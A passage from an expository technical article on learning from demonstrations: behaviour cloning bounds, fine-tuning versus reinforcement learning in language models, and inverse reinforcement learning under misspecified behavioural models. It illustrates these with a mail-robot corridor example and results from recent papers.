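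The proof that mistakes are rare takes a few lines. In any round, let $B$ be the weight of the hypotheses that count both answers as correct. Let $D$ be the weight of those that allow only the demonstrated answer, and $O$ the weight of those that allow only the learner's own. Because the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, $O+B \ge D+B$, and so $O\ge D$. The update discards $O$, keeps $B$ and doubles $D$, so the new total satisfies

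$$2D+B \;\le\; D+O+B \;\le\; \text{the old total}.$$

The total weight therefore never rises above its starting value, $|\mathcal{R}|$. The true hypothesis is never discarded, because the demonstrator is always correct, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the total, so

$$2^M\le|\mathcal{R}|, \qquad\text{or}\qquad M\le\log_2|\mathcal{R}|.$$

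With eight hypotheses, the learner can make at most three mistakes, however many questions follow. It makes all three in the following sequence, where the true hypothesis is $h_8$, each question has two candidate answers, and ties go to the wrong answer.

| Question | Hypotheses behind the learner's answer | Hypotheses behind the demonstrated answer | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $h_1$ to $h_4$ (weight 4) | $h_5$ to $h_8$ (weight 4) | 2 each for $h_5$ to $h_8$ |
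| 2 | $h_5$, $h_6$ (weight 4) | $h_7$, $h_8$ (weight 4) | 4 each for $h_7$ and $h_8$ |
| 3 | $h_7$ (weight 4) | $h_8$ (weight 4) | 8 for $h_8$ |

A fourth mistake would raise the weight of $h_8$ to 16, when the total can't exceed 8.

A plain majority vote among the surviving hypotheses would also make three mistakes here, but it can do much worse. Suppose that on every question, all the surviving hypotheses except $h_8$ accept a particular wrong answer, and all but one of these also accept the demonstrated answer. Each demonstration then eliminates one hypothesis. If ties go against it, the majority voter makes seven mistakes before only $h_8$ remains. The weighted learner makes only one mistake, which doubles the weight of $h_8$ to 2. On the next question, the demonstrated answer therefore has a total weight of 7 and the wrong one has 6, and the learner answers every question correctly from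 then on.

To get a policy for future use, the learner runs the algorithm once through the training set and stores the policy from each step. For a new question, it picks one of these policies at random. With correct demonstrations, the expected share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$. A softer update, which reduces weights instead of setting them to zero, handles demonstrators who are sometimes wrong. The learner's value is then compared with the demonstrator's, and the shortfall shrinks more slowly, at worst as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

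The algorithm doesn't need to identify the true hypothesis, which is often impossible. It also never learns the full set of correct answers. It would keep sending the mail robot through A because that satisfies every remaining hypothesis, and those trips would provide no evidence for C.

The main obstacle is computation, because a direct implementation stores a weight for every hypothesis, and the number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward model. The bound is also less impressive for large models. A reward model with a billion 32-bit parameters has up to $2^{32\text{ billion}}$ settings, so the bound allows 32 billion mistakes. The paper leaves open how to approximate the method for language models and which class of rewards to use.

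### When cloning is the best method

Maximum likelihood failed in the 20-answer case because the demonstrator's policy, "always say $y^*$", was not among the candidates. If someone adds it, its likelihood is 1 after any number of demonstrations, the learner adopts it and every answer is correct. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this holds in general. If the class $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy and that policy is deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the clone satisfies

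$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward over a whole run, such as a drive or a generated text. $R$ is the largest possible total, $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $\pi^\star$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the clone. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 recorded runs and a total reward between 0 and 1, the clone's expected total reward is at most about 0.085 below the demonstrator's, with 95% confidence. The guarantee also holds for poor demonstrators, so the clone of a poor driver is only guaranteed to be almost as good as that driver.

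The number of steps in a run, $H$, doesn't appear in the bound. Earlier analyses had an extra factor of $H$ because one early mistake can take the clone into situations the demonstrator never faced, where it makes more mistakes. Foster and colleagues avoid this factor by asking whether the clone and the demonstrator ever choose differently during a run. The two visit the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. The result assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Otherwise, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $H$.

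They also prove that no method can improve on cloning in general. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, there are problems with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses at least a constant times $H/n$, even methods that let the learner act and ask the demonstrator what to do at each step.

A demonstrator who chooses at random is harder to learn from, and the clone's shortfall may then shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This slow term depends on how much the chosen actions differ in value, so it vanishes if the demonstrator alternates between equally good answers.

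The two papers therefore disagree about the assumption, and both sets of theorems hold. Cloning is optimal if the policy class is small and contains the demonstrator. It is an empirical question whether these conditions hold for a language model fitted to the writing of thousands of people.

### Lost variety in language models

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned nine models from several families on general instructions or on 100,000 worked maths problems, and found that the range of answers narrowed. Some of the models had only been pretrained, which matters because most public models have already had other training that could narrow their answers.

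They attribute the loss to the model neglecting patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. The forgetting fits the earlier calculation, in which each demonstration lowered the probability of answers that were already likely under the model.

Their remedy, a loss called TOFU, addresses both. To limit forgetting, it applies the log-loss to a sharpened version of the model's probabilities, in which likely tokens become likelier still. Once the sharpened version fits the demonstrations, there is little pressure left on the real probabilities, which can stay more spread out. To protect rare patterns, TOFU also multiplies each update by a factor that depends on the probability $p$ of the demonstrated token:

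$$g(p,\gamma)=(1-p)^\gamma-\gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p.$$

With $\gamma=2$, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets about 3% of the usual update, while one at 0.1 gets about 122%. Klypa and Cherednichenko report that the output is more varied than with the ordinary loss and similar in quality.

Lost variety may not matter to someone who wants one correct answer. It matters more when developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A model can't be rewarded for a solution it never tries. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) used a loss that encourages variety only where several continuations are reasonable. After reinforcement learning, average scores on eight maths benchmarks were 2.06 points higher than with the ordinary loss for one model and 1.20 points higher for another. These modest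 gains suggest that lost variety was a limited handicap in these tests.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can raise the scores of correct answers that nobody demonstrated. The earlier model gives three correct answers a probability of 0.3 each and one wrong answer 0.1. A gradient step on the expected reward changes each score by $\eta\,\pi(b)\,(r(b)-V)$, where $V$ is the current expected reward, 0.9. With $\eta=1$, all three correct answers gain 0.03 and the wrong one loses 0.09. The second and third answers gain without being demonstrated because the reward function counts them as correct. The method doesn't guarantee variety, though, because if one correct answer starts out more likely than the others, its score rises faster.

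*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared the two methods on tasks whose rules changed after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24, using each exactly once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the rules each time. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images, and the base model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. The table shows results under the changed rules, given as the share of card games solved and the share of navigation steps that were correct.

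| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The collapse in navigation is what we would expect if the model had learned to answer with compass points whatever the prompt asked for. But reinforcement learning had advantages besides its objective. A program checked every answer and gave feedback on errors, and the model could try again. Reinforcement learning also started from a model that already had some fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the format of its answers.

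Later work questions how broadly the title's conclusion applies. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can match or exceed reinforcement learning if the training data are suitable. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' examples had no long written reasoning, and that another influential comparison used relatively short training. It adds that many comparisons measure how well a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it extends new ones.

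The most detailed reply concerns the number of answers each method learns from. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on maths and twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did about as well in maths but worse on the other tasks. However, reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, so it had eight times as many answers to learn from.

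Hou and colleagues then enlarged the fine-tuning set in stages. With about 39,000 correct solutions, the number produced during reinforcement learning, fine-tuning did almost as well as reinforcement learning on the other tasks. Adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, which brought the set up to the total number of attempts, closed the gap. This result fits poorly with the desirability assumption, since most of the examples were now wrong. Solutions with wrong final answers can still contain many correct steps, which may explain the result.

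The source of the solutions mattered too. With one solution per problem, the best set took 70% from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 30% from a larger model, Qwen3-14B. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, that mixture scored 21.3, compared with 1.1 for solutions from the larger model alone and 45.7 for reinforcement learning. A score of 1.1 is far below chance, so many of the errors were probably failures to give an answer in the expected form. With the full number of attempts, a mixture of 90% from the reinforcement-learning model and 10% from the larger model beat reinforcement learning on the average of the other tasks. Because most of that mixture came from the reinforcement-learning model, the experiment shows that fine-tuning can pass on gains from reinforcement learning, but not whether fine-tuning could produce them without it.

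Part of the benefit of more data seems to come from uncommon solution methods. A language model labelled the methods in the training solutions and found 138, most of them uncommon. Larger training sets included more of the uncommon methods, and models trained on those sets used these methods more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them.

A theorem in the same paper connects this to questions that each have $K$ correct answers, one common in the demonstrations and the others rare. A simplified one-layer model learns to answer the training questions correctly with either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gives each correct answer a probability close to $1/K$. The test changes the questions so that only one of the $K$ answers is still correct, much as the builders left the robot with only corridor C. Reinforcement learning still succeeds. Fine-tuning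 succeeds if the remaining answer made up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations, but if its share was $1/K$ or less, the model is right at most half the time. The proof covers a single training step from a starting point that favours no answer, and real models do not start from there.

### Deriving a reward from the demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks no program can check whether an answer is right. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) derives a reward from the demonstrations. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five measures of topic, and length. A simple statistical classifier learns to tell demonstrated answers from the model's own, using only these numbers, their squares and their products. An answer's reward is the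 logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that it is a demonstration. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to increase this reward, and PARED refits the classifier as the model's answers change.

Two answers with the same eight feature values get the same reward, however different their wording. So, unlike the log-loss, PARED doesn't penalise a good answer just because nobody demonstrated it. It still matches the frequencies of features, though not of whole answers, so a correct answer of unusual length can get a lower reward.

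In the main test, GPT-5.1 wrote up to 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 400 new prompts for each audience. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
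| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

PARED was better than fine-tuning when demonstrations were scarce and worse when they were plentiful. With 4,000 demonstrations, combining the two was clearly best. The second stage reused the same demonstrations, so fine-tuning had not extracted everything useful from them. Maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after fine-tuning gave 73.8%, worse than fine-tuning alone, so the classifier had learned something about the demonstrations beyond "more helpful and more harmless is better".

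The classifier had also learned that demonstrations tend to be long. When Wiliński and colleagues stopped refitting it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier then usually rated the model's answers as more like demonstrations than the real ones, and the win rate fell to 58.1%. Refitting kept answers near 648 tokens. Without refitting, removing length from the classifier's features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7%.

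One language model wrote the demonstrations and another judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect a style that the judge favours. The reward also depends on more than the demonstrations, because it uses helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a model with its own training. With a different learner, Gemma 3-4B, fine-tuning followed by PARED won 61.8% of comparisons, but fine-tuning followed by direct optimisation of those two scores won 75.9%.

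## Inferring a goal from a demonstrator who may act badly

PARED rewards answers for resembling the demonstrations, including their mistakes. Other forms of inverse reinforcement learning try to recover the goal behind the behaviour, so that a robot can pursue it more competently than the person who taught it. This requires a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how people's actions follow from what they want, and people are hard to model. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do themselves, and other work finding that people in risky situations are consistently cautious or daring, even when acting differently would serve them better.

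### One behaviour, many rewards

A delivery takes many steps, so a reward learner scores the whole trip by adding up the rewards along the way, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. It looks for rewards that would explain the recorded trips. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can do the same thing for different reasons, so many reward functions usually fit the same trips.

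Part of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change any decision, and neither does giving the robot a bonus for reaching the middle of a corridor and taking it away when the robot leaves, with an adjustment for the discount. Researchers call the second change *potential shaping*. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by scaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

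The remaining ambiguity can affect what the robot does. Suppose the demonstrator had used A on all 100 trips, and the learner assumes only that people choose one of the best options. The scores (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) both fit the record, but the robot would take a different corridor under each once A closes. Scoring every corridor zero also fits the record, since no corridor would then be better than A.

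### How the Boltzmann model reads a habit

A common way to allow for mistakes is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its reward:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(b)}}.$$

The *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. In tasks with several steps, $R(a)$ stands for the total discounted reward still attainable after the action.

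Under this model, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, so a few bad examples do little to distort the inferred goal. If the member of staff had used A on 95 trips and steered into the car park on the other five, the learner would score the car park 2.9 below A at $\beta=1$. A clone would still drive to the car park once in every 20 trips.

The actual corridor record is more of a problem. Dividing the probability of A by that of B removes the sum, which leaves

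$$R(A)-R(B)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{\ln 9}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the 9-to-1 habit becomes a reward gap of about 2.2, and with $\beta=2$ a gap of about 1.1. No finite $\beta$ gives the true gap of zero, because the model assigns equal probabilities to equally good options however carefully the demonstrator chooses, so it cannot represent a habit. More trips in the same proportions would only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong estimate. The error for C is larger. At 95% confidence, 0 trips out of 100 are compatible with a probability of up to about 3%, so C's inferred reward is at least 3.4 below A's when $\beta=1$.

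### Which errors in the model matter

Nobody knows the right $\beta$ for a real person, but using the wrong value often doesn't matter. A wrong value stretches or shrinks every gap, but Skalse and Abate prove that it doesn't change the ranking of all policies. Their results assume a learner with unlimited data and a world with finitely many situations and actions.

If the learned reward only has to have the right optimal policies, the demonstrator can depart much further from the Boltzmann model. Any departure is acceptable as long as the most probable actions in every situation are exactly the optimal ones. The theorem also requires every action to have a nonzero probability, although Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to cope without this. A clumsy driver who misses one turn in three can satisfy the first condition. The corridor demonstrator does not, because all three corridors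 are optimal but only A is the most probable. The learned reward then has a single optimal policy, which is always to take A.

Another common choice, the optimality model, assumes that the demonstrator takes all the optimal actions and no others. Skalse and Abate show that it is not robust to any departure from this assumption. Because the model ignores how often each action occurs, it would correctly treat A and B as equals. But it would also rule out C, and a single wrong turn into the car park would make the car park look as good as A.

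Both models also need the right discount and correct information about where each action leads. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the effect of errors in either with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for almost any two functions picked at random. If the learner's discount differs from the demonstrator's by any amount, or the learner is at all wrong about where actions lead, there are cases in which the learned reward is about 0.5 or more from the true one.

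One of their examples has a robot on a slippery grid. The command "right" moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with a probability of one third, and the other commands slip in the same way. Suppose that the true reward is −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left and zero for straight moves up or down. On average, "right" earns

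$$\frac{-1+2+2}{3}=1,$$

while "left" earns −1 and the other two commands earn nothing. The demonstrator therefore steers right. A learner that believes the floor is dry, so that the robot always goes exactly where the demonstrator steers it, will conclude that straight moves to the right are good. If the robot then works on a dry floor, it will keep moving right and lose a point each time, when moving left would have gained one.

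Assuming a slightly wrong discount can do similar damage if large rewards nearly cancel. Suppose a detour gives a reward of 90 at once and −100 one step later, while a direct route gives 0.5. With a discount of 0.9, the detour is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the demonstrator takes the direct route. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.89 would value the detour at 1 under the true reward function and predict that the demonstrator takes it. When the demonstrator goes direct, the learner would give the true reward function a low probability.

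Slight changes in the observed behaviour can mislead even a learner with the right discount. Under any continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change can correspond to a distance close to 1 between the inferred rewards. Someone who hardly cares about the outcome acts almost at random, and a tiny shift in that behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate show that the problem remains even when rewards close to zero are excluded.

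These are worst cases, and many of them depend on rewards with large parts that almost cancel. The discount result, for instance, no longer holds if the learner knows that only a single step earns reward, such as handing over the parcel. Errors can also offset each other. A robot that plans with the same wrong discount as the learner, in the same building, will still favour the demonstrator's most probable actions, because the learner chose the reward to reproduce them. The mistake matters when the building changes, or when someone takes the learned reward to describe what the person wants.

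### Separating goals from biases

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) against learning the behavioural model from the same data as the goal, an obvious alternative if fixed models are wrong. In Skalse and Abate's summary, if a learner infers both at once from a single stream of data and prefers the simplest joint explanation, there are always degenerate solutions that fail to solve the problem.

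Any explanation of behaviour combines a goal with a way of acting on it, and an error in one can make up for an error in the other. If someone always uses corridor A, three explanations predict every trip: they like A and choose what they like, they dislike A and reliably choose what they dislike, or they don't care and have a habit of turning left at the mail room.

Choosing the simplest explanation, the usual tie-breaker in science, is little help here. The explanation in which the person likes A and the one in which they perversely choose what they dislike differ by two minus signs, so they are about equally simple. The habit explanation may be simpler than either, since it needs no goal at all. A true account of a real person, with tiredness, forgetfulness and a colleague who likes coffee, will be longer than all of them, so a learner that favours short explanations has no reason to choose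 it.

One reply is that people never infer goals from behaviour alone. They also rely on *normative assumptions* about which behaviour is evidence of a preference and which is a mistake. For example, most of us assume that people usually choose what they want, and that someone who turns round halfway down a corridor, swearing, went that way by mistake. The Boltzmann model is also such an assumption, since it rules out the perverse demonstrator. The original argument shows only that we cannot derive these assumptions from behaviour and simplicity, not that they are false. Engineers therefore have to choose them, and if they choose badly, more demonstrations of the same kind will not correct the error.

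Another reply is to model human biases in more detail. Skalse and Abate mention work by Evans and colleagues on people who discount hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays, and by Singh and colleagues on people who are sensitive to risk. Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, in which a tiny mismatch can be as bad as a large one. But psychologists would have to identify each bias before engineers could include it.

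Shah and colleagues tried instead to learn the biases from data, in a separate step from learning the reward, and ran into significant practical difficulties. Separating the steps makes most sense if the goal is already known for some tasks. A program could observe how a person plays a game with known scoring rules, learn what kinds of mistakes they make, and allow for those mistakes when the person does a task whose goal is unknown. This assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both tasks, which may not hold for someone who is careful at work and reckless at games.

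The impossibility result also concerns a single source of data. An engineer could ask the member of staff whether A is better than C. An honest "no, I just always go that way" would answer a question that the 100 trips left open, although people don't always know why they do things. Several remedies below add this kind of evidence.

### When the reward has no term for what matters

The discussion so far has assumed that the true reward is among the learner's candidates. In robotics, engineers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as height above the table or distance from an obstacle, and the robot learns only the weights. If the person cares about something the features leave out, no choice of weights will give the true reward.

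Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this with people who correct a robot arm by pushing it. In their example, a woman pushes the arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot measures its distance from the table but not from her. Her push also happens to lower the arm, so the robot learns to move closer to the table. The usual update is

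$$\theta' = \theta-\alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ holds the cost of each feature, $\alpha$ is the size of the step, and $\Phi$ gives the feature totals for the robot's planned path $\xi_R$ and the path after the push, $\xi_H$. If the push lowers the arm by 5 cm, the update raises the cost of height, because it attributes any change in the known features to what the person wanted.

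A more careful Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all the possible weights, would have the same problem. Those weights would still apply only to the features on the list, so every answer it compared would be wrong.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to learn less from corrections that the known features explain poorly. If the woman had wanted the arm lower, she could have pushed straight down, which takes less effort than pushing it sideways and lowering it by accident. The robot works out the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed the known features by the same amount, compares it with the actual push $u$, and estimates

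$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. If the actual effort $\|u\|^2$ is 10 and the gentlest push would have taken 9, then $\hat\beta$ is 3.5. If the gentlest push would have taken only 3, it drops to 0.5. From pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, the robot has learned which values are typical of corrections to known features and which are typical of corrections to unknown ones. It uses these to estimate the probability that a new push concerns a feature it knows, and updates the weights less when that probability is low.

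In a test with 12 participants, a robot carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that participants had to correct, and the new method brought its path significantly closer to the desired one than the usual update did. When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about the same. Overall, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method.

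The method limits the damage but doesn't teach the robot what the person meant, so the woman would have to push the arm away again next time. It also assumes that people correct the robot efficiently. A clumsy push towards the table looks much like a skilful push away from the body, and the robot would learn little from either.

Instead of using a fixed list of features, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network to score the robot's states directly. Their program makes small random changes to each demonstrated path, then trains the network to score the original higher than the altered versions. They report that their method learns new or unexpected tasks more accurately than methods with preset features.

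It replaces the list of features with a local form of the desirability assumption, which is that the person's actions were better than slight variations on them. For a shaky demonstrator, some of those variations may well be improvements. A network can also fit the same few demonstrations in many more ways than a short list of weights can, so the ambiguity grows. Bobu and colleagues had the same worry about replacing their features with a richer model, since a single correction is very little data compared with all the features that might be missing.

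### Ranking imperfect demonstrations

If no single demonstration is good, differences in quality between them can still reveal the goal. T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. It looks for a reward under which the better of two demonstrations usually scores higher, with the probability

$$P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\frac{e^{R(\xi_1)}}{e^{R(\xi_1)}+e^{R(\xi_2)}}.$$

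This is the Boltzmann model again, but here it describes the person who ranks the demonstrations. Suppose three deliveries took ten, eight and six minutes, and an observer prefers the faster ones. A reward that falls with time explains the ranking and also favours a four-minute delivery, which nobody demonstrated, whereas copying the best trip would take six minutes. The four-minute delivery is an improvement only if faster is still better beyond the range of the examples. If it requires running into people, and none of the recorded trips was fast enough for that to happen, the ranking can't show that the faster delivery is worse.

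D-REX, which Brown and colleagues published the following year, removes the need for a human ranking. The program first clones the demonstrations, then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions and ranks the noisier runs lower. This ranking relies on noise making performance worse, which is plausible for a task that takes skill. In the corridor example, however, the clone never uses C, and noisier versions sometimes do. Runs through C would therefore rank lower, and the program could learn to avoid C even though nothing is wrong with it.

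### Adding comparisons to demonstrations

People can also compare paths that the robot proposes. A comparison of two paths gives at most one bit of information, much less than a full demonstration, but the robot can choose which paths to ask about. DemPref, a method by Bıyık and colleagues, starts with one or more demonstrations, which give the robot a rough estimate of the feature weights. The robot then asks the user which path is better in each of a series of pairs, selecting the pairs whose answers should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights.

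In simulations, adding one demonstration greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed. One demonstration and 10 comparisons produced weights as close to the true ones as 30 comparisons alone did in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a reaching task for a Fetch robot arm. Using three demonstrations instead of one slowed learning in the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, because several poor examples made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

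Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people train a physical Fetch arm to get its gripper as close as possible to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each participant trained it once with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, using five demonstrations, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants gave the demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard, which many found hard. The robot then worked in scenes that differed from the training scene.

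In many cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations did not even reach for the goal. It had learned too large a penalty for being near the block, and in one of the test scenes the block was closer to the robot than before. As a made-up example, suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1 and the true penalty is 1 per unit of closeness to the block, but the robot has learned a penalty of 3. In training, reaching the goal involves 0.2 units of closeness, so the true total is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the learned total is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Reaching is worthwhile under both penalties, so they can't be told apart from the training scene alone. If a new scene requires 0.5 units, the true total is 0.5 but the learned total is −0.5, so the robot stays where it is.

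The participants significantly preferred DemPref for how well the robot did the task, and significantly more of them would rather use it in future. They did not find it easier to use, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate. Bıyık and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training scenes would also have helped the robot that learned only from demonstrations.

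Comparisons can show that two options are equally good when demonstrations cannot, at least if people can give that answer. Later versions of the questions included the answer "about equal". In the model for these answers, with its usual setting, a person who finds two options equally good chooses "about equal" 46% of the time. If the gap is really 2.2, as the Boltzmann model inferred for A and B, the person chooses it 19% of the time. A few such answers from different people would therefore be good evidence that the corridors are equally good. However, the robot has to choose to ask about them, and DemPref still relies on a fixed list of features and a model of how people make mistakes when they answer.

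### Labelling mistakes

A comparison shows which of two options is better, even if both are bad. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, give this as a reason to have people label individual actions in a recording as good or bad instead. Their method adds a penalty to an ordinary imitation loss. With their settings, the penalty for an action labeled "bad" is $\pi(a\mid s)\ln 10$, where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability the learner gives to that action. The penalty is 0.69 at a probability of 0.3, and it reaches zero only when the probability does.

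They tested this on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal along a particular route. The training data included 50 imperfect demonstrations, in which people circled the goal without reaching it, and between 10 and 50 good ones. A person watched replays of the imperfect demonstrations and labelled them. With the strongest imitation method, the labels cut the share of steps spent in forbidden areas by up to 92% on one route. On a second route, where the imperfect demonstrations contained little of the desired behaviour, the reduction was at most 67%.

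The largest reduction, 98%, came from a swimming task in which the simulated creature had to keep below a speed limit. A program, not a person, labelled those recordings, marking every breach of the limit as bad. Poole and Lee then measured success by counting breaches, so the labels and the test used the same rule. The results for the two routes are better evidence of what human feedback can do, but they also depended more on the amount of feedback, and labelling only a fifth of the imperfect demonstrations helped little.

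When someone marks an action as good, the method penalises every other action in that situation, so approving a trip through A would count against B and C. Poole and Lee found that the "good" labels could be left out of the route tasks with almost no loss, so it may be safer to mark only mistakes. The method also assumes that the learned policy gives some probability to every action an ideal policy would take. A clone of the corridor record gives C zero probability, and labelling the recorded trips would not change that.

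### Verbal critique

A label of good or bad doesn't show the robot how to improve. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use short written critiques of each action in a recording. A critique covers how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good and how the robot should move instead. The training data consist of a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality.

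A small language model first learns from both sets to predict the critique from the situation and the action, so it learns what good and bad actions look like. The robot's policy then trains on the expert demonstrations with two losses. The first is ordinary behavioural cloning, and the second penalises the policy if its action makes the expert's critique less likely than the expert's own action does. For example, if the expert's critique describes a steady approach to the box, moving away from the box makes that description less likely and incurs a penalty.

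The table shows success rates on four simulated robot-arm tasks, averaged over five training runs. Two of the comparisons replace the words in the critiques with a single score or a few fixed categories. DemoDICE, an earlier method, also uses the mixed data but no critiques.

| Task | Cloning | Single score | Categories | Critique | DemoDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 54.8% | 63.6% | 82.0% | 80.4% | 82.0% |
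| Sweep a block to a target | 76.0% | 88.4% | 85.2% | 90.0% | 68.4% |
| Push two blocks to two targets | 34.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 47.2% | 3.6% |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 66.4% | 63.6% | 65.2% | 67.2% | 67.2% |

Critiques helped most, compared with the other methods, on the two-block pushing task, which has several valid strategies. On the lid task, critiques beat cloning by more than 25 percentage points, but so did the fixed categories and DemoDICE, so the critiques' wording may have contributed little there. Critiques made almost no difference on the peg task, which requires very precise movements.

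Critiques also made the robot less dependent on a clean set of expert demonstrations. In another test on the lid task, Yang and colleagues used the critiques to select the examples to imitate, but set the filter so loosely that only about a third of the selected data came from experts. Cloning then succeeded 50.0% of the time, while the critique method succeeded 71.3% of the time.

Yang and colleagues generated all of these critiques with a program that measures quantities such as the distance to an object and the state of the gripper, then assembles suitable phrases. When they instead used critiques from o4-mini, an OpenAI model released in 2025, success on the lid task fell to 55.2%, about the same as with critiques shuffled at random. The model's advice on how to move agreed with the program's only 18.8% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that critiques have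 to be accurate to be useful.

Flann and Dietterich's objection to hand-written rules for chess patterns also applies here, because an engineer who can write such a program already knows much of what the robot should learn. For the mail robot, the program would have to describe a trip through C as favourably as one through A, and even then the cloning loss would still bias the robot towards A.

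## Behaviour that reflects what was possible rather than what was wanted

Labels and critiques are evaluations of the recorded actions, so they can't show when the demonstrator had no alternative. If builders had kept corridor C locked during the month of recording, all 100 trips through A and B would deserve praise, but the robot would still wrongly learn that nobody wants to use C. Li and colleagues studied this problem in a program that learns how a person prefers to do tasks.

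### Plans as sentences

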